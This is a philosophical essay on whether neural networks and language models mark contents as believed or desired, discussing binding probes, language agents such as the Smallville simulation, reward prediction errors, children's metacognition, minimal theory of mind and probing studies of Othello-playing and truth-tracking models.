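Multiplying each row by the matching number in b and adding the results gives what the network believes, which is (1, 0), or c1, in situation A and (0, 1), or c2, in situation B. Paul Smolensky proposed this kind of representation in 1990 as a general way for neural networks to record which thing fills which role.

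With these markers, the top row of the grid is a belief store and the bottom row a desire store. But the method also works with b = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (0.8, −0.6). The rows for situation A are then (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and neither contains either content. Reading the grid with b still gives 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0), which is c1. So a network could have a belief box in the functional sense even though its beliefs and desires are spread over the same units.

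A marker of this kind would be easy to miss. With the original markers, adding a grid with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) turns wanting c1 into believing c1, but if the network also wants c2, it will still want c2. Researchers looking for a single steering direction that turns every desire into a belief would therefore not find one, even though the network marks all its contents in the same systematic way. Outer products are also large. With contents of 10,000 numbers and five attitude markers of five numbers each, the grid would have 50,000 entries.

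The arithmetic binds the marker b to a particular content, but the way the rest of the network uses b determines which attitude it marks. If the network acted to bring about whatever it read using b, then b would mark desires, not beliefs.

### Binding in a language model

A language model has a separate list of activations for each token, so it doesn't have to fit everything into one vector. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied how the model Tulu-2-13b tracks which facts go with which people, using texts such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

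Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that the vector for "Alice" is roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part that works as a tag. The vector for "Laos" has a matching tag, while "Bob" and "Peru" have a different pair of matching tags. When researchers swap the tags on the two names, the model answers as though Alice lives in Peru and Bob in Laos.

To find where the tags are, Feng and colleagues moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then worked out which small changes to the name and the country, made together, would restore the right answers. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the tags. The researchers found these dimensions using texts about two people, but could also use them to swap tags in texts about three.

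They used these tags to build what they call propositional probes. One probe picks out the names in a text, and others pick out countries, jobs and foods. The method then pairs each country, job or food with the name whose tag matches best. Each text contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered exactly the right six in 97 per cent of texts written from simple templates, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of stories translated into Spanish. Many of the errors were small, and the overlap between the recovered facts and the real ones (the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in at least one) was 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 for the three kinds of text.

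The researchers also began some texts with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The model's answers about the template texts were then completely correct for only 7 per cent of them, but the probes were completely correct for 98 per cent. This is good evidence that the model can represent what a text says even when its answers don't match it.

Feng and colleagues describe the recovered facts as the model's beliefs about the text. But the probes' output doesn't include the model's attitude toward those facts. A reader of a novel also represents where the characters live, without believing that they exist. To show that the model believes the text rather than just following it, researchers would need to look at how it uses those facts elsewhere.

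### Does a shared tag make a proposition?

Matching tags also may not amount to a complete content. The tags on "Alice" and "Laos" show that the two belong together, but not whether Alice lives in Laos, was born there or is afraid to go back. The probing method adds "lives in" whenever it finds a country, because that is the only relation between a person and a country in the researchers' small world. Its measure of how well two tags match is also symmetric, so a high score for "Ana" and "Ben" would not distinguish Ana trusting Ben from Ben trusting Ana.

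The model, unlike the probe, can answer the question "Where does Alice live?", and swapping the tags changes its answer. So it must combine the tags with information about the relation at some point, perhaps only when a question requires it. A dispositionalist could say this is enough for the model to have the whole content. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences would want a single structured state, which Feng and colleagues haven't shown exists. If it doesn't, an attitude marker would have to attach to several separate parts, or to the tag they share.

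Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether models represent who does what to whom. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar so that word order alone would not show who was acting. In three models, probes on the full activations identified who was acting with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy. Probes on the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activations that a recent method translates into words, were only 57 to 59 per cent accurate, slightly worse than probes on a random part of the same size.

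The high figures come from training and testing the probes on the same pairs of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues tested probes on a pair they had left out of training, accuracy on the full activations fell below chance at the end of the sentence and was only 59 to 64 per cent at the word for the person. These results are weak evidence for a general representation of roles. The result for the workspace still matters to anyone hoping to read off attitudes, because a list of active concepts such as "key", "door", "believe" and "want" has the same gap as the vector (2, 2).

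*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of dimensions that carries information about relations. The set's position changes between contexts, but the mappings between positions follow a consistent pattern. If attitude markers worked like this, a probe trained in one context could fail in another even though the marker was still there.

### Keeping a log of attitudes

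Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build "thought logging" systems, which would use the computational facts about an AI system to list its attitudes over time. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. A full log may be impossible, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests listing only active attitudes, or the most important ones.

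The words "goal" and "judge" appear in the log, but they needn't correspond to anything separate inside the chess program. The logging system could infer from the program's behaviour that it treats winning as a goal. If the program did have attitude markers, the logging system's job would be easier, because it could read each marker along with its content.

Chalmers thinks it is "not out of the question" that some features found in language models specify attitudes, and that some mechanism binds them to propositions. He doesn't claim that anyone has found this, and says it isn't obvious from published work that features encode attitudes such as goals. A feature's label doesn't establish that it encodes an attitude, as the "sycophancy" unit showed. Training a probe for goals would require independent information about what the network's goals are.

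Even a complete list of a network's features might leave out how they fit together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) suspect that neural networks contain more than a list of feature directions, and point out that most computer programs contain data structures. Structure is essential for attitudes because a network that believes c1 and wants c2 could have the same active features as one that believes c2 and wants c1.

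### Agents with goals written in English

The clearest examples of attitude markers are in language agents, programs that combine a language model with text files and a way of acting. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, these files record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language, and the program determines what the language model does with each.

Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's observations to a file and passes the important ones to the language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

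Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something if its file says so, and desires something if its file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". So a sentence counts as a belief unless it is marked as a desire. If someone moved the sentence about the party from the agent's goals to its observations, the agent would probably plan to attend the party rather than organise it.

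The English words matter because the language model has learned from human writing how people with a given desire tend to act. If a programmer replaced "You desire that" with a string of letters the model had never seen, the agent would probably stop pursuing the goal, unless other text explained the string or the program handled those sentences separately. This leaves open whether a marker that works this way depends on a concept of desire. The files also don't show how the language model keeps the attitude attached to the right content after reading the sentence, so the problem of binding arises again inside the network.

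Marking a content as a belief is different from representing that someone believes it. In *Connectionist Meta-Representation for Propositional Attitudes* (1993), Barnden asked how a neural network that doesn't manipulate symbols could represent other people's attitudes. A symbolic program can represent Ben's belief with one expression that refers to another, such as "Ben believes S", where S stands for "the key is in the chest". It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a network whose representations are patterns of activation.

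Barnden considered three things a network's patterns could refer to: its own patterns, formal expressions like those in logic, or sentences of a natural language such as English. He argued briefly that using natural language avoids some of the problems with the other two, and noted that people already tend to think of beliefs as inner speech. On his view, a network needs to be able to think about sentences even if it doesn't use them to think.

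A Smallville agent's file could contain both "The key is in the drawer" and "Ben believes that the key is in the chest". The agent would then have a belief about the key and a belief about Ben's belief. It should look for the key in the drawer but expect Ben to look in the chest.

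## Does marking a content as believed take a concept of belief?

In a Smallville agent's file, a goal starts with the words "You desire that". The words mark the sentence as a goal, but they are also *about* an attitude. If every attitude marker were about an attitude in this way, any network that used markers to distinguish its beliefs from its desires would represent its own beliefs as beliefs. This would lead to Davidson's conclusion that believers need the concept of belief, without his claims about surprise. Here is a reconstruction of the argument:

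1. A system with several attitudes must mark which one it takes to each content.
2. The marker represents the attitude.
3. A system that represents an attitude has a concept of it.
4. A system that has concepts of attitudes has a theory of mind.
5. So every system that has beliefs has a theory of mind.

Chalmers suggests that some features might specify attitudes, which is close to the first two claims, but he doesn't infer that a system with such features has a theory of mind.

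The argument has a small gap, because a system that had only beliefs would not need to mark them off from other attitudes. Stalnaker's definitions would fill this gap, because if belief is partly a matter of acting in ways that would satisfy one's desires, then every believer has desires as well as beliefs.

Someone who accepts the argument's premises could conclude that simple systems have no beliefs. A chess program does not represent its opponent as thinking anything, so it wouldn't believe that its queen is on d1, however well it plays. By the same reasoning, researchers should test a language model for theory of mind before they say that a probe reads its beliefs.

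Someone else might find the conclusion absurd. If a cat believes that it is time to be fed, and cats have no theory of mind, then at least one premise is false. This person might reject the idea that attitudes are labelled contents. Belief would then depend on how the whole system behaves, and researchers would have no reason to look for attitude markers inside networks.

Both uses rely on the claims in the middle. If a marker can mark a content as believed without being a concept of belief, a network could have markers and beliefs without having a theory of mind.

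### Does every system need markers?

The thermostat keeps its reading and its setting in separate places, so it doesn't need to mark which is which. A system can therefore have several attitudes without attaching a marker to each content.

A defender could use "marker" more loosely, to mean whatever makes a state a belief rather than a desire. The first premise would then be true, but the wire from the thermostat's sensor would also be a marker, and there seems to be little reason to say that the wire represents an attitude.

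Even a system that uses labels might not have one for belief. A Smallville agent labels only its desires, so the argument would imply that it has a concept of desire but not of belief.

### Does a marker describe anything?

On many computers, each file has a permission bit, a single 0 or 1 that determines whether programs may change the file. When a program tries to write to the file, the operating system checks the bit and allows or refuses the change. Flipping the bit makes an editable file read-only.

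Suppose a backup program keeps its own list of read-only files. If someone changes a file's permission bit and the program doesn't update its list, the list describes that file incorrectly. The permission bit can't be wrong in this way, because it determines the file's status rather than describing it.

An attitude marker seems more like the bit. If a network believes whatever carries a certain marker, it can't mistakenly mark something it doesn't believe. It might mark a false content, such as that the key is in the chest when it is in the drawer, but then the network has a false belief about the key, and the marker is working normally.

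Whether the marker represents belief depends on the theory of representation. According to Chalmers, on many theories an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards, or some combination of the two. The marker carries information about belief, since it is present exactly when the network believes something. But if it is attached to the content that the key is in the chest, it sends the network to the chest, and nothing the network does as a result has to be directed at its own beliefs. Chalmers also mentions a condition from Harding (2024), that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. The marker fails that condition if it can't be present without the belief.

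One reply is that people can make something true by saying it. When Ben says "I promise to return the key", he makes a promise and also says that he is making one. But he can use the word "promise" to say that Ana promised, or that he never did. A bidder who raises a paddle at an auction commits herself without describing her bid. A marker whose only use is to make the network rely on a content is more like the paddle, because it produces that reliance without describing it.

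The words "You desire that" are a less clear case, because people use them to describe desires. A language model that understands them might represent the agent as wanting something, in addition to helping the program pursue it. That would be a reason to think this particular marker describes an attitude, but not that every marker must.

### What if the network has to understand its markers?

A defender might answer that a marker is useless unless the system understands it. But if a network has to know that a certain tag means "believed", it needs a belief about the tag, and by the first premise it has to mark that belief too. If it uses the same tag, it must already understand the tag to have the belief that was supposed to explain its understanding. If it uses a new tag, it needs a belief about the new tag, which also has to be marked, and so on without end.

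Accounts of reasoning face a similar problem. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that when someone infers a conclusion, she takes it to follow from her premises. In a paper on inference, the philosopher Nicholas Shea points out that this condition is hard to meet without requiring an explicit second-order belief. That requirement seems overly intellectual and threatens a regress. At some point, a thinker has to go from one thought to the next without consulting a belief about how to do it.

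The defender could say that understanding a marker is a skill and not a further belief. On this view, the network understands the marker if it relies on marked contents in the right way. This stops the regress, but an operating system "understands" permission bits in the same sense.

### Can a simple signal represent another representation?

The strongest case for meta-representation in simple systems comes from research on how animals learn about rewards. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) argues that a signal in the brains of many animals is a meta-representation. He holds that the animals need no concept of representation to have it, although meta-representation is commonly considered a sophisticated achievement.

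The signal is a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward the animal gets, V is the reward it expected, and δ is the error. In an example from de Font Reaulx, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward value of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the mouse comes to expect more reward after the sound.

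The mouse need not correct its expectation all at once. Starkweather and Uchida describe a standard rule on which the expectation changes by the error multiplied by a learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, three trials with cheese and one without would go like this:

| Trial | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
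| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The errors shrink as the mouse learns, and the missing cheese on the fourth trial produces a large negative one.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a pattern like this in monkeys' brains. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper of the same title, describes their results. The monkeys had learned that a signal, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before a squirt of juice. Certain neurons that release dopamine became more active after the signal, but didn't respond to the juice that followed. They did respond to juice that came without the signal. If the signal came but the juice didn't, their activity dropped when the juice was due.

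A slightly longer formula explains why the neurons respond to the signal. The error is the reward received, plus the reward the animal expects from its new situation, minus the reward it expected before. Suppose the juice is worth 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the monkey receives nothing yet but now expects 1, so the error is (0 + 1) − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is (1 + 0) − 1 = 0. When it doesn't arrive, the error is (0 + 0) − 1 = −1.

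By Shea's test, a signal is a meta-representation if the conditions for it to be correct concern the *content* of another representation. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag. Saying that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is a comment on the representation but not on its content, whereas saying that the price is lower than last week is a comment on its content. According to Shea, a reward prediction error passes the test because it indicates how much the animal's expectation differed from the reward. He thinks it also functions as an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion.

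By this test, the error signal in the simple system that expected a coin in a pocket might also be a meta-representation, though the system wouldn't have the general idea that beliefs can be false.

### Does the error signal have to be about the expectation?

A critic could say that the signal is only about rewards. Perhaps it indicates that this piece of cheese was better than usual, with no reference to what the mouse expected.

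Suppose that the mouse has had cheese worth 1 on every trial for months, and an experimenter then reduces its stored expectation to 0.2. The next piece of cheese, also worth 1, would produce an error of 0.8. On the critic's interpretation, this signal means "better than usual", which would be false because the cheese was exactly as good as usual. The signal would be true on Shea's interpretation, that the expectation was 0.8 too low. Raising the expectation would be the right response, which supports Shea's interpretation over the critic's.

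The critic might reply that the signal is only an instruction, such as "go up by 0.8", and doesn't indicate anything. This is harder to rule out. The instruction is a good one only because the expectation was too low, which is some reason to think the signal also indicates that the expectation was too low. But a thermostat's signal to the furnace is likewise good only because the room is too cold, and some people would hesitate to say the signal describes the room.

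Shea's argument also concerns a particular kind of signal. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* notes that, in the framework he relies on, the error concerns a single estimate of the reward for some behaviour. In this respect, the framework is much simpler than theories on which the brain predicts its inputs at many levels, and the paper leaves open whether the brain works that way. So even if Shea is right about dopamine, it doesn't follow that every quantity engineers call an "error" is a meta-representation.

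If he is right, representing a representation is much easier than people usually assume. But this doesn't show that attitude markers describe attitudes. A marker that makes something a belief can't be wrong in the way a reward prediction error can, for example when noise in the brain produces a signal of 0.5 but the real gap was 0.2. The error signal also indicates how far off an expectation was, without classifying it as an expectation rather than a wish.

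Shea's view creates a problem for the third premise, that a system that represents an attitude has a concept of it. He holds that error signals represent the content of an expectation without the animal having a concept of expectation. These signals occur in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps even insects, and it would be very surprising if an insect had a concept of expectation.

### What does a concept of belief add?

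In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known account of what it takes to have a concept. According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that Ana is tall, and who has the concept of being happy, can also think that Ana is happy. If they can think about Ben, they can also think that Ben is tall.

If Ana has the concept of belief, she should therefore be able to have many thoughts that use it. A marker that only makes a system treat a content as true wouldn't provide these thoughts:

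| Thought | Why the marker isn't enough |
| --- | --- |
| Ben believes that the key is in the chest. | The marker affects only what the system itself believes. |
| I don't believe that the key is in the chest. | The lack of a marker doesn't represent that lack. |
| I believed that the key was in the chest, and I was wrong. | Once the marker is gone, nothing records that it was there. |
| If Ben believes that the key is in the chest, he will look there. | The system would have to consider a belief without having it. |
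| I want Ben to believe that the key is in the chest. | Belief is part of what the system wants here, but the marker isn't part of any content. |

In the toy network, the same marker could attach to the key's being in the chest or to the door's being open. This makes the marker general only in the sense that the network can believe many things. The concept of belief lets Ana think *about* believing, by different people and at different times.

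People hear speech sounds in fairly sharp categories, even though the sounds vary continuously. In a paper on concepts, Shea says that the representations responsible for this aren't concepts unless they are also recombinable parts of thoughts, which they typically aren't. Someone can hear the difference between "b" and "p" without being able to think about either sound. A network could likewise distinguish believed contents from wanted ones without being able to think about belief or desire.

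A defender might say that Evans asks too much, and that the marker may be a very limited concept that applies only to what the system itself currently believes. People can use the word "concept" that way. But a system with only this concept couldn't think that anyone else believes anything, or that its own past beliefs were false, so it would be much harder to argue that it has a theory of mind.

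### Knowing that one is unsure

A system might also have to identify its attitudes in order to judge how reliable they are. Suppose Ana tries to remember where she left the key and isn't sure. To judge how likely she is to be right, it seems she must recognise that she is remembering and not guessing or imagining. *How does metacognition work?* sets out a view like this, on which people infer their own attitudes by applying to themselves their ability to understand other minds. On this view, evaluating whether one knows something requires a thought about one's own state, such as "I have this memory".

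The philosopher Joëlle Proust disagrees. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she argues that people and animals can monitor and control their own thinking without representing their mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition and distinguishes it from conceptual metacognition, which relies on beliefs and theories about oneself.

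Her account draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat's work on how people judge their memories. People often rely on cues from the process of remembering, such as how long an answer takes to arrive and how many alternatives come up. If "in the chest" comes to Ana at once, she feels sure. If it comes slowly, along with "in the drawer" and "in my coat", she feels unsure and checks all three. The feeling guides what she does, but she can have it without thinking about remembering.

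Young children seem to do this before they can pass the standard false-belief task. Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken (2008) taught three-year-olds (average age three and a half) which items went together, then tested their memory and let them skip questions. When the children later had to answer every question, they did better on the ones they had chosen to answer than on those they had skipped.

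Bernard and colleagues (2014) gave three-year-olds a visual task that let them skip trials, and also tested them on false-belief tasks. The children chose sensibly when to skip, but how well they chose didn't correlate with their false-belief scores. A missing correlation is weak evidence that two abilities are separate, because a study can easily fail to detect a real connection.

Paulus and colleagues (2013) found a more direct contrast between the confidence children reported and where they looked. Children of about three and a half learned which objects went with which animals, then picked an object for each animal and rated their confidence on a scale of five smileys. Their stated confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had remembered correctly. Something in the children seems to have tracked how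 well they remembered, even though they couldn't report it reliably.

Lyons and Ghetti (2013) found that children's decisions to skip matched their reported confidence, and took this to support the view that metacognition requires attributing states to oneself. Proust points out that Lyons and Ghetti had first taught the children to connect feelings of uncertainty with the right words, so the training may partly explain the match.

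Carruthers and Williams (2019) question whether all of this should count as metacognition. They say that metacognition, as traditionally understood, has to represent one's thinking to some degree and not only control it. They consider the possibility that a creature monitors its own thinking in a way that resembles perception and doesn't use concepts. According to Proust, Carruthers instead explains the evidence from animals and children by a basic kind of questioning that isn't about their own minds. If either he or Proust is right, a three-year-old can skip a hard question without thinking "I don't believe either answer".

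Suppose a neural network that identifies animals in photographs gives each possible answer a probability, and gives no answer if the highest is below 0.8. If its probabilities are reasonably accurate, it will tend to skip the photographs it would get wrong. It doesn't need a concept of belief to do this, because it only has to compare the highest probability with 0.8.

These results don't explain how a system distinguishes believing something from wanting it. Ana's feeling of uncertainty helps her decide whether to rely on a memory, but it might not help her notice that she was only supposing something. So Proust's work shows that a system can monitor its own thinking without concepts of attitudes, but it doesn't show whether the system could tell all its attitudes apart this way.

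### Does a theory of mind need the concept of belief?

According to the fourth premise, a system with concepts of attitudes has a theory of mind. This is more plausible than the two premises before it, but it isn't obviously true. Ana could understand that Ben's beliefs may be false without having any idea how people come to believe things. She would have the concept of belief but couldn't predict where Ben will look for the key.

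Someone without the concept of belief can also predict what others will do. In papers from 2009 and 2013, the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill described a way to do this, which they called a minimal theory of mind. It uses two relations that are simpler than belief. A person *encounters* an object if it is, roughly, near her and in view. She *registers* the object at a place if that is where she most recently encountered it. Someone with a minimal theory of mind expects people to act as though things are where they register them.

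This is enough to pass the Sally and Anne task. Sally encountered the marble in the basket, and she was away when Anne moved it to the box. So Sally registers the marble in the basket and will look for it there. Predicting this requires keeping track of Sally, the marble and the basket, but it doesn't require thinking of Sally as representing anything.

The method can give the wrong prediction. In the task with a pen that is also a rattle, if hearing the object counts as encountering it, the character last encountered it at the second box. A minimal theory of mind therefore predicts that the character will look for the pen there, but four-year-olds correctly say that the character will look in the first box.

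Bogdan describes a similar ability in young children and apes. On his account, understanding someone's gaze means recognising that the person is related to something, in what direction, and to what. Suppose a small child sees Ben watching Ana, who is looking at the chest. Bogdan thinks the child may just notice that Ben is looking towards Ana and then look for herself to find out what is there, without representing Ben as seeing that Ana sees the chest. He also cites Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 finding that eighteen-month-olds recognise when someone tries to do something and fails. Bogdan argues that very young children can recognise this kind of mismatch between a person and the world without representing anyone's attitude to a proposition.

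A minimal theory of mind isn't a counterexample to the fourth premise, because it shows that a system can have some theory of mind without the concept of belief, not that it can have the concept without a theory of mind. But it weakens the argument's conclusion. Whether "theory of mind" means the full ability or the minimal one, a believer needs more than markers to have it. Even the minimal one requires information about what Sally has encountered, which marking one's own contents doesn't provide. A network could correctly mark all its beliefs and desires and still have no way to predict where she will look.

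### How many attitude-concepts would a system need?

If the argument worked, a system would need a concept for each attitude it marks. The number of concepts would depend on which attitudes are basic.

David Lewis imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. As Chalmers recounts, each result would be stated in the form that Karl believes or desires a proposition to some degree at some time. Lewis hoped to keep the list of basic attitudes small by analysing all other attitudes in terms of belief and desire, and said that if this couldn't be done, the others should be included too.

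Hope and fear are good candidates for this treatment. Ana hopes that the key is in the chest if, roughly, she wants it to be there and thinks it might be. She fears that it is in the river if she wants it not to be there and thinks it might be. If her degree of belief that it is in the river falls to zero, her fear should go away, even though her desire hasn't changed. A system that worked like this would need to mark only beliefs and desires, each with a number for its strength. According to the five-step argument, it would then need only the concepts of belief and desire, and it could hope and fear without a concept of hope or fear.

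But the analysis may leave something out. Suppose Ana and Ben both badly want to find the key and both think they have a one in ten chance. Ana could be hopeful and keep planning what she will do when they find it, while Ben has given up. If their beliefs and desires are the same, then hope involves something more. A defender of the analysis could say that Ana must also have some further desire, such as a desire to think about finding the key, but that would need its own argument.

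If hope and fear don't reduce to belief and desire, a system might need to mark six attitudes. It could do this with three binary digits instead of six separate labels, using 000 for belief, 001 for desire, 010 for intention, 011 for supposition, 100 for hope and 101 for fear. The last digit would then be 1 for desire, supposition and fear, which have no obvious common name. A researcher who found only this digit might not realise that it was part of an attitude marker.

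The argument would also become harder to accept, because an infant who is afraid of a loud noise would need a concept of fear as well as a concept of belief. A rat that is afraid of a cat would also need a concept of fear, if its fear is an attitude to a content and the rat has a marker for that attitude.

Chalmers expects that ordinary categories such as belief and desire may be too crude to explain AI systems, and that researchers may have to develop new ones. Suppose a network had an attitude to some contents that was partly like supposing and partly like intending, and that no human had ever had. According to the five-step argument, the network would have a concept of this attitude just because it used a marker for it, even if nobody had yet thought of the attitude.

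## What can a probe show about what a model believes?

A linear probe turns a list of activations into a probability. It takes the activations h from one layer of a network and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is the probe's direction, with one weight for each activation. The score along that direction is w·h, and b shifts the cut-off. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns any score s into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a high score gives a value close to 1.

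In the earlier example, the activations (2, 5, 1) score 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If b is −1, s is 2 − 1 = 1 and p is 0.73. Researchers penalize the probe by −ln(p) when the right answer is yes and by −ln(1 − p) when it is no. The penalty here is therefore 0.31 if the text places the key in the chest and 1.31 if it places the key somewhere else.

To lower the penalty, researchers nudge each weight in proportion to the matching activation. One small step changes w to about (0.65, 0.13, 0.83) and b to −0.97, which raises p to 0.86. They repeat this over many texts without changing the network, then freeze the probe and test it on new ones.

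The second weight rose from 0 to 0.13 only because the second activation was high for this text. If that activation is high for most of the training texts about chests for an unrelated reason, perhaps because those texts are longer, the probe will keep using it.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its dataset, as well as on the network. A powerful enough probe could learn to work out the answer even if the network doesn't represent it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network wasn't trained on these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scored 97 per cent on nouns and verbs but 95 per cent on the random labels, the first score would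 be weak evidence that the network represents the difference between nouns and verbs.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

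A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. Suppose half of a set of texts put the key in the chest. Someone who hasn't seen the activations then needs 1 bit of information to know whether a given text puts it there. If a probe's average penalty on new texts is 0.2 bits, the activations must supply at least 0.8 bits, and a better probe might find more.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that cannot use it for their task. Harding's test for use is to remove the information and see whether the network's output gets worse.

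It is difficult to remove only the information being tested. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly preferring "waves" to "wave". Researchers then remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if they also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, that could be the reason. Harding therefore asks for an edit that leaves the readings of probes for every other property roughly unchanged. She accepts that real experiments can only approximate this.

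The test for misrepresentation instead checks whether changing the activations corrects an error. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. If changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun corrects the judgement, BERT had misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including this third condition. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. That seems right, since a network could represent every word correctly and still fail because of a fault elsewhere.

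### A board inside a network

The best evidence that a network uses what a probe finds comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board.

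After training on 20 million random games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

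They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, which was not much better than they did on a network with random weights. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and about 26 per cent wrong on the random one. The random network is a control because it receives the same moves. If the probe had been working out the board from a record of the moves, it should have done well on both networks.

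That isn't conclusive, because training might have made the record of moves easier to read. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could in principle learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct a board that the network doesn't represent. The edits mentioned earlier, which changed the colour of a tile, are important for this reason. Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced boards a legal game could reach and 1,000 that produced boards no legal game could reach. After each edit, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the *edited* board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

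The linear probes had failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained the probe to classify tiles by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Suppose the score along some direction is +1 for the mover's tiles and −1 for the opponent's. A black tile then scores +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so no cut-off on that direction separates black from white.

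Editing was also simpler with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the activations at each layer and got an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a tile's colour, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The average was 0.02 when they erased a tile.

The board only partly explains how the network plays. From about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the legal moves before the layer where the complete board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect it has a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Edits still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board as well as the shortcut. The basic finding also holds beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned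 the layout of the board.

The labels "mine" and "yours" were chosen by Nanda and colleagues, and they don't show that the network thinks about itself, since it can track whose turn it is without representing anyone's mind. Its vocabulary has no word for belief, and nothing in its training data describes what a player thinks. Whether it *believes* that a tile is black is less clear. It relies on the board in roughly the way a believer would, but it only predicts legal moves and doesn't try to win, so on Stalnaker's definitions it may lack the desires that beliefs require. That would be one reason to deny that it has beliefs, and it doesn't depend on whether the network has attitude-concepts.

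### Probes for truth

The Othello probes need a separate direction for each square. A language model can process statements about almost anything, so researchers looked for one direction that would separate the statements it takes to be true from the rest.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations for true and false sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were very accurate on such sentences, but Herrmann and Levinstein write in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the datasets contained no negations. In an earlier paper, the two had added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It fell even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

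Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that doesn't need to know which sentences are true. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and trained a probe to make this quantity small on average:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Researchers could apply this method even to a question nobody knows the answer to, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

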